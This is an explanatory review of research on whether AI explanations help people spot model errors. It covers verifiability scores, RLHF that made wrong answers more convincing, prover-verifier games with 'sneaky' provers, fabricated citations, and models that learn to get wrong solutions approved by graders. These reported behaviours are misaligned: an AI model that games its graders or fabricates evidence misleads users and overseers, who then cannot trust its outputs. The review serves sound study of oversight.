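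Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A calculation by Cohen and colleagues gives some idea of how this might work. If the AI's answer on the visual puzzles had stood whenever its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the person's answer had stood otherwise, accuracy would have been 69.5%. The people who saw the probabilities achieved 60.5%.

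The researchers worked this out afterwards from the same answers, and no one has tried the rule with new participants. The rule also depends on the AI being less certain when it is wrong. On the law questions, the AI was often almost certain of its wrong answers, so the rule would not have prompted people to think about many of them.

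## Whether better models give explanations that are easier to check

Pauses, warnings and payments are meant to change how people read an explanation. Developers could instead improve the explanation itself. Explanations might also improve without that effort as models become more capable. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* with questions in maths and general knowledge, and concluded that more accurate models do not give explanations that make their mistakes easier to spot.

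### A balanced score

A rater can make many correct judgements just because the model is usually right, or because its answers are easy to judge without an explanation. Zhu and colleagues designed a score that takes both into account.

A rater first judges whether each answer is right without seeing its explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. A rater then judges the answers again with the explanations. The balanced verifiability score is the average of the rater's accuracy in the four groups, with each group weighted equally.

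In this invented example, a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones:

| | Number of answers | Rater who accepts everything | Rater who uses the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, accepted at first** | 6 | 0% correct | 50% correct |
| **Wrong, rejected at first** | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| **Right, rejected at first** | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| **Right, accepted at first** | 80 | 100% | 100% |
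| **All correct judgements** | 100 | 90% | 95% |
| **Balanced score** | | 0.5 | 0.825 |

A rater who accepts everything scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. A rater who rejects everything, or who keeps every first judgement regardless of the explanation, also scores 0.5.

If the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are each averaged over their two groups, the score equals 0.5 plus half the discrimination, which is the difference between the two rates. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a discrimination of 60 percentage points.

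### Students and language models as raters

Most of the raters were small language models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To find out whether these models judge answers as people do, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of maths and reading. The students judged answers to 40 competition maths problems, and half of the answers were right. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with explanations. The study varied whether the answer was right and whether it had an explanation, but not the quality of the explanation.

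The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. With only about 145 judgements of each kind, the difference has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, so it is weak evidence that explanations can hurt, though the researchers take it as a sign of that. The students had up to four minutes per problem and could evidently work out many of the answers themselves, so the explanations had little to add.

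The explanations helped the language models more. When the models had to answer immediately, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. They were about as accurate without explanations (85.0%) if they could reason first.

For the main experiments, the researchers chose the settings that best matched the students' judgements. The models reasoned first when they judged an answer without its explanation, but replied at once when they saw the explanation. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5, which is usually considered moderate, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only language models, not students, made the judgements used to compare weaker models with stronger ones and models before and after training.

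### Scores during training and across models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it on example answers, and then on preferences, which teaches it to produce the kind of answer that raters favour. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through these stages. The results for one of them, Tulu 3.1, on grade-school maths problems were as follows:

| | Model's accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers caught, if accepted at first | Wrong answers caught, if rejected at first |
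|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text prediction only** | 32.4% | 0.737 | 70.3% | 89.7% |
| **After example answers** | 65.9% | 0.854 | 71.7% | 87.2% |
| **After preference training** | 82.2% | 0.823 | 60.2% | 82.4% |
| **Final model** | 88.2% | 0.839 | 65.6% | 83.0% |

Preference training made the model more accurate, but raters caught fewer of its wrong answers. Of the wrong answers they had accepted at first, raters caught 71.7% with the explanation before preference training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, which removes clues that an answer is wrong.

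In the paper's full results, the balanced score was 0.05 to 0.13 higher at the end of training than at the start in all eight comparisons (two models, each on four sets of questions). The paper nevertheless describes the score as stagnant during training. Preference training lowered it for both models on grade-school maths and raised it in the other six comparisons.

In all eight comparisons, preference training led raters to accept more of the answers they had at first rejected, both right and wrong. The explanations seem to have become more convincing whether or not the answer was right. Adding an explanation had the same effect on people in several earlier experiments.

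The researchers also compared seven finished models. These are the results for maths:

| | Accuracy, grade-school | Score, grade-school | Accuracy, competition | Score, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B** | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| **Tulu 3.1 8B** | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
| **Grok-4** | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
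| **DeepSeek-V3** | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

On grade-school maths, the four most accurate models had the four lowest scores. Zhu and colleagues report the same trend on all five sets of questions, but the results on competition maths do not fit it well. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score there and got 90.3% of the problems right, and Grok-4 had the same score as OLMo 2 but more than twice its accuracy.

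### Are the remaining errors just harder to spot?

A score can fall even if the explanations have not got worse. Suppose a weak model makes 30 mistakes in 100 answers, of which 24 are arithmetic slips and 6 are subtle misreadings of the problem. Raters catch 75% of the slips and 10% of the misreadings, which is 62% of all the mistakes. If a better model makes only the six misreadings and explains them in the same words, raters catch 10% of its mistakes.

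Sorting answers by the rater's first judgement only partly controls for difficulty, because it just separates them into easier and harder ones. An accurate model's mistakes may be among the hardest in both groups. Small language models that have to reply immediately may also be unable to find these mistakes, even if a careful person could.

The most accurate models also make few mistakes to analyse. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each set, so a model with 98% accuracy gives about four wrong answers. These are the only answers in two of the four groups, which together make up half of the score. Some of the published accuracy figures don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 200, so the exact counts are unclear.

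Users may also be better off with a model that scores lower for ease of checking. On grade-school maths, 22.1% of Llama 3.1's answers were wrong, and raters missed 24% of the mistakes in one group and 41% in the other, or about 5 to 9 mistakes per 100 answers. Someone who accepted every answer from DeepSeek-V3 would let through about 4 per 100. The low score matters more when people must catch the few remaining mistakes, for example because a single one could do serious harm.

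### Rewriting the explanation and keeping the answer

This objection doesn't apply when researchers change the explanation but keep the answer the same. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations in numbered steps, in a formal style or in simpler language. On grade-school maths, all three styles lowered every tested model's score. Rewriting the least certain explanations in more hesitant language helped little, because the models were often confident when they were wrong.

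Two methods raised the score, and both added information:

- **Comparing several attempts.** A model compares the explanation of a maths answer with other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites it to point out possible errors. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083.
- **Checking each claim.** A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks the claims in an explanation one by one, and a rewritten version marks those that are false or impossible to verify. On general knowledge questions, this raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

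Comparing attempts did not reliably help with general knowledge. In maths, a mistaken step often produces a disagreement between attempts, but a model can repeat the same false fact every time.

The second method helps raters partly by giving them notes on what another AI has already found, much as the maze path did by turning blue after it crossed a wall. Only language models judged the rewritten explanations, so it is unclear how much the notes would help people, or whether people would accept false notes too.

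### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers a model gave before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

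In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They could read the passage, a model's answer and its argument for that answer. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and one based on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on such tests.

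Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. Evaluators also made more mistakes:

| | All judgements that were mistaken, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, general reward** | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Questions, specific reward** | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
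| **Programs** | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Since each question had only two options, the model must have given the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument differed. The rise in overreliance on these questions therefore can't come from harder questions or more tempting answers. This is unusually direct evidence that one explanation can mislead people more than another, even when the answer is the same.

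Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contained signs that they were wrong. Some started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Kim and colleagues found that contradictions made people doubt wrong answers, so training that removes contradictions without correcting the answer takes away a useful warning.

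The programs changed in a similar way. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not become less careful.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. Evaluators of the passage questions were often unsure, because the training had not encouraged the model to argue well.

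### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code for this experiment and found that the model had little chance of learning to answer the questions correctly. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

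Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

Critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but they doubt that the experiment shows how often this happens in standard training. Wen and colleagues replied that human evaluators realistically have limited information. That is a fair point about hurried evaluators, but it doesn't justify showing the model only a fragment of the text.

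Both findings can be true. If neither the model nor the grader can tell which answer is right, the model can earn more reward only by arguing better, but if both have the passage, it can also earn more by answering correctly. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would have found the remaining 28% of wrong answers more convincing than before.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

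Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no reward for persuading people, but it can make solutions hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths. As training continued, its solutions became longer, often solved the same problem several times and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

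The researchers then tried to train a model whose solutions a much smaller model could check. Each round had three steps:

1. The small model, called the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The large model, called the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned the most for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.
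3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training material and started the next round.

Ideally, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a similar model could write. In practice, the verifier only became harder to fool.

Over several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the ones the model wrote before training, and they were correct much more often. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only to give correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

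The results for people do not separate right solutions from wrong ones, so if later solutions were right more often, someone who accepted every solution would also have seemed to improve. This can't explain why people became worse at judging the model trained only for correctness, because its accuracy was rising at the time.

People also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If the finding holds, the training that produces clearer solutions also produces a model better at hiding mistakes. The method requires problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it only on grade-school maths.

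They suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows this approach, training a separate "translator" to turn a fixed model's solutions into a form that is easier to check. The system did not lose accuracy, but measuring the benefit for human readers remains future work.

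### When approval is the reward

Overreliance does harm beyond a single bad decision when people's judgements also train the model, because a grader who approves a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more answers like it.

Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and graders approve right answers at rate *a* and wrong answers at rate *b*. The share of answers they approve is:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

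If a model is right 60% of the time, and graders approve 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, they approve 68% overall. Raising the model's accuracy by 10 points would increase approval to 71%. Making its wrong answers more convincing, so that graders approve 60% of them, would increase approval to 72%. Training the model on the graders' approval would therefore reward the more convincing wrong answers slightly more than the improved accuracy.

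The reward for greater accuracy depends on the graders' discrimination (*a* − *b*), or how much more often they approve right answers than wrong ones. If they approved only 10% of wrong answers, the same gain in accuracy would raise approval by 7 points instead of 3. Better checking therefore increases the reward for accuracy. But according to Wen and colleagues, feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend very little time on each judgement.

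Approval may reward the wrong thing in citations, since people seldom open them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training, the training stages that follow learning to predict text, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A scoring model that saw only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

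This doesn't show that rewards caused the fabrication. Post-trained models also follow instructions better, including requests for sources they don't have, and that could explain it instead. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the reward during training.

AI graders can have similar weaknesses. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge model scored answers against a list of criteria. During training, the answers increasingly included statements that they met the criteria. The judge could give these answers high scores even when the requested explanation was missing. Scores fell when the judge had to quote supporting text and ignore such statements.

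*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model was rewarded when an evaluator model approved its solutions. The model's accuracy improved at first, but collapsed with much longer training. Its reward kept rising because it had learned to get wrong solutions approved. Its reasoning also became formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Including known answers for just 1% of the training problems prevented the collapse. This safeguard is easy to apply in maths, but questions like which health project deserves funding have no known answers.
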